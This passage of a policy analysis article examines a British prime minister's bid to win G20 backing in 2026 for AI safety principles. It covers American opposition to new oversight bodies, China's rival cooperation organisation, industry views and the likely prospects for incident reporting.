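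He also chose the G20 because of how it had responded to the financial crisis. He told the General Assembly that governments had agreed on common principles through the G20 and then carried them out at home, and that he wanted the same approach for AI. Gordon Brown chaired the London summit of April 2009, where leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial rules. The board can't punish a bank, but its members have put many of its recommendations into their own laws, so voluntary agreements can become binding.

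The parallel is weaker in other respects. In 2009 banks had already failed and the American government wanted coordinated rules. In 2026 the worst AI accidents had done limited damage, and the American government was asking the G20 not to create anything like the Financial Stability Board for AI.

The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, argued that each G20 presidency since China's in 2016 had strengthened a shared framework on AI, and that members had deliberately kept this work separate from their other rivalries. The American presidency of 2026 then cast doubt on both claims.

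### The obstacles

In early December Politico described the obstacles facing Burnham. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) ("A 'coalition of the willing' for AI"), Enikos' Greek account of the analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable.

The United States is the largest of these. Hours before Burnham's UN speech, Trump rejected what he called attempts to create a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and said America would "encourage it, not rein it in". A White House official had already said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026).

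At a meeting in North Carolina in early September, G20 ministers backed the American position in a set of Carolina Principles, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Britain was among the countries behind the ministers' consensus statement, as Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) notes. So less than three weeks before Burnham asked for global standards, his government had endorsed a statement that the Americans could later cite against him.

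Still, there may be more room for agreement than Trump's language suggests. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the US and the EU often end up dealing with the same safety concerns, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). The White House's own accord requires companies to hire outside auditors, which is close to Burnham's third principle. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) also reported tension within the administration, between the Commerce Department and the White House's technology office.

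Burnham has responded to the American objection mostly through his tone. He promised Trump a measured approach and told MPs he wanted "guardrails", a word he made a point of crediting to the president. His four principles also require no new international body. That makes the compact easier for Washington to accept, but would leave nobody responsible for checking whether countries kept to it.

On 16 July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with headquarters in China. Chinese officials may prefer to develop standards there, where they have more control. Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at a Washington think tank, said that China's progress had made the US administration keener to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem", according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off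 Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). Each side could therefore see a British standard as helping the other. Burnham's reply is that the UK talks to both, which is true but may not be enough.

People in the AI industry disagree about how far governments should intervene. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and told MPs that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the September meeting that authorities should regulate "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm. Elon Musk argued there that strict intervention would hold back progress.

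Huang's objection is strongest against rules about recursive self-improvement, where the harm has not happened yet. It hardly applies to incident reporting, which deals with things that have happened or nearly happened. If the UK can get only one of its principles into a firm agreement, incident reporting is probably the one to try for.

Doubts within the British government seem to be partly about Burnham himself. He admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, and said it was hard to believe how much more important AI had become in his four months in office. According to Enikos, some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp. This is gossip, but a prime minister who came late to a subject depends heavily on his advisers, and other governments will notice if those advisers disagree.

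The UK has less than a year between Miami and Manchester to turn four sentences into something the G20's members will sign, which is a short time for diplomacy. AISI has also seen models improve at hacking so fast that standards officials write in the spring could be out of date by the summit. AISI's early publication helps with the diplomacy, because negotiators will have a text to argue about from the start.

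If consensus fails, the UK could go ahead with willing countries, as Norway and Finland did with the Call for Control. A smaller compact would still cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, as well as Mistral AI if France joined and Cohere if Canada joined. It would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic unless they agreed to it themselves.
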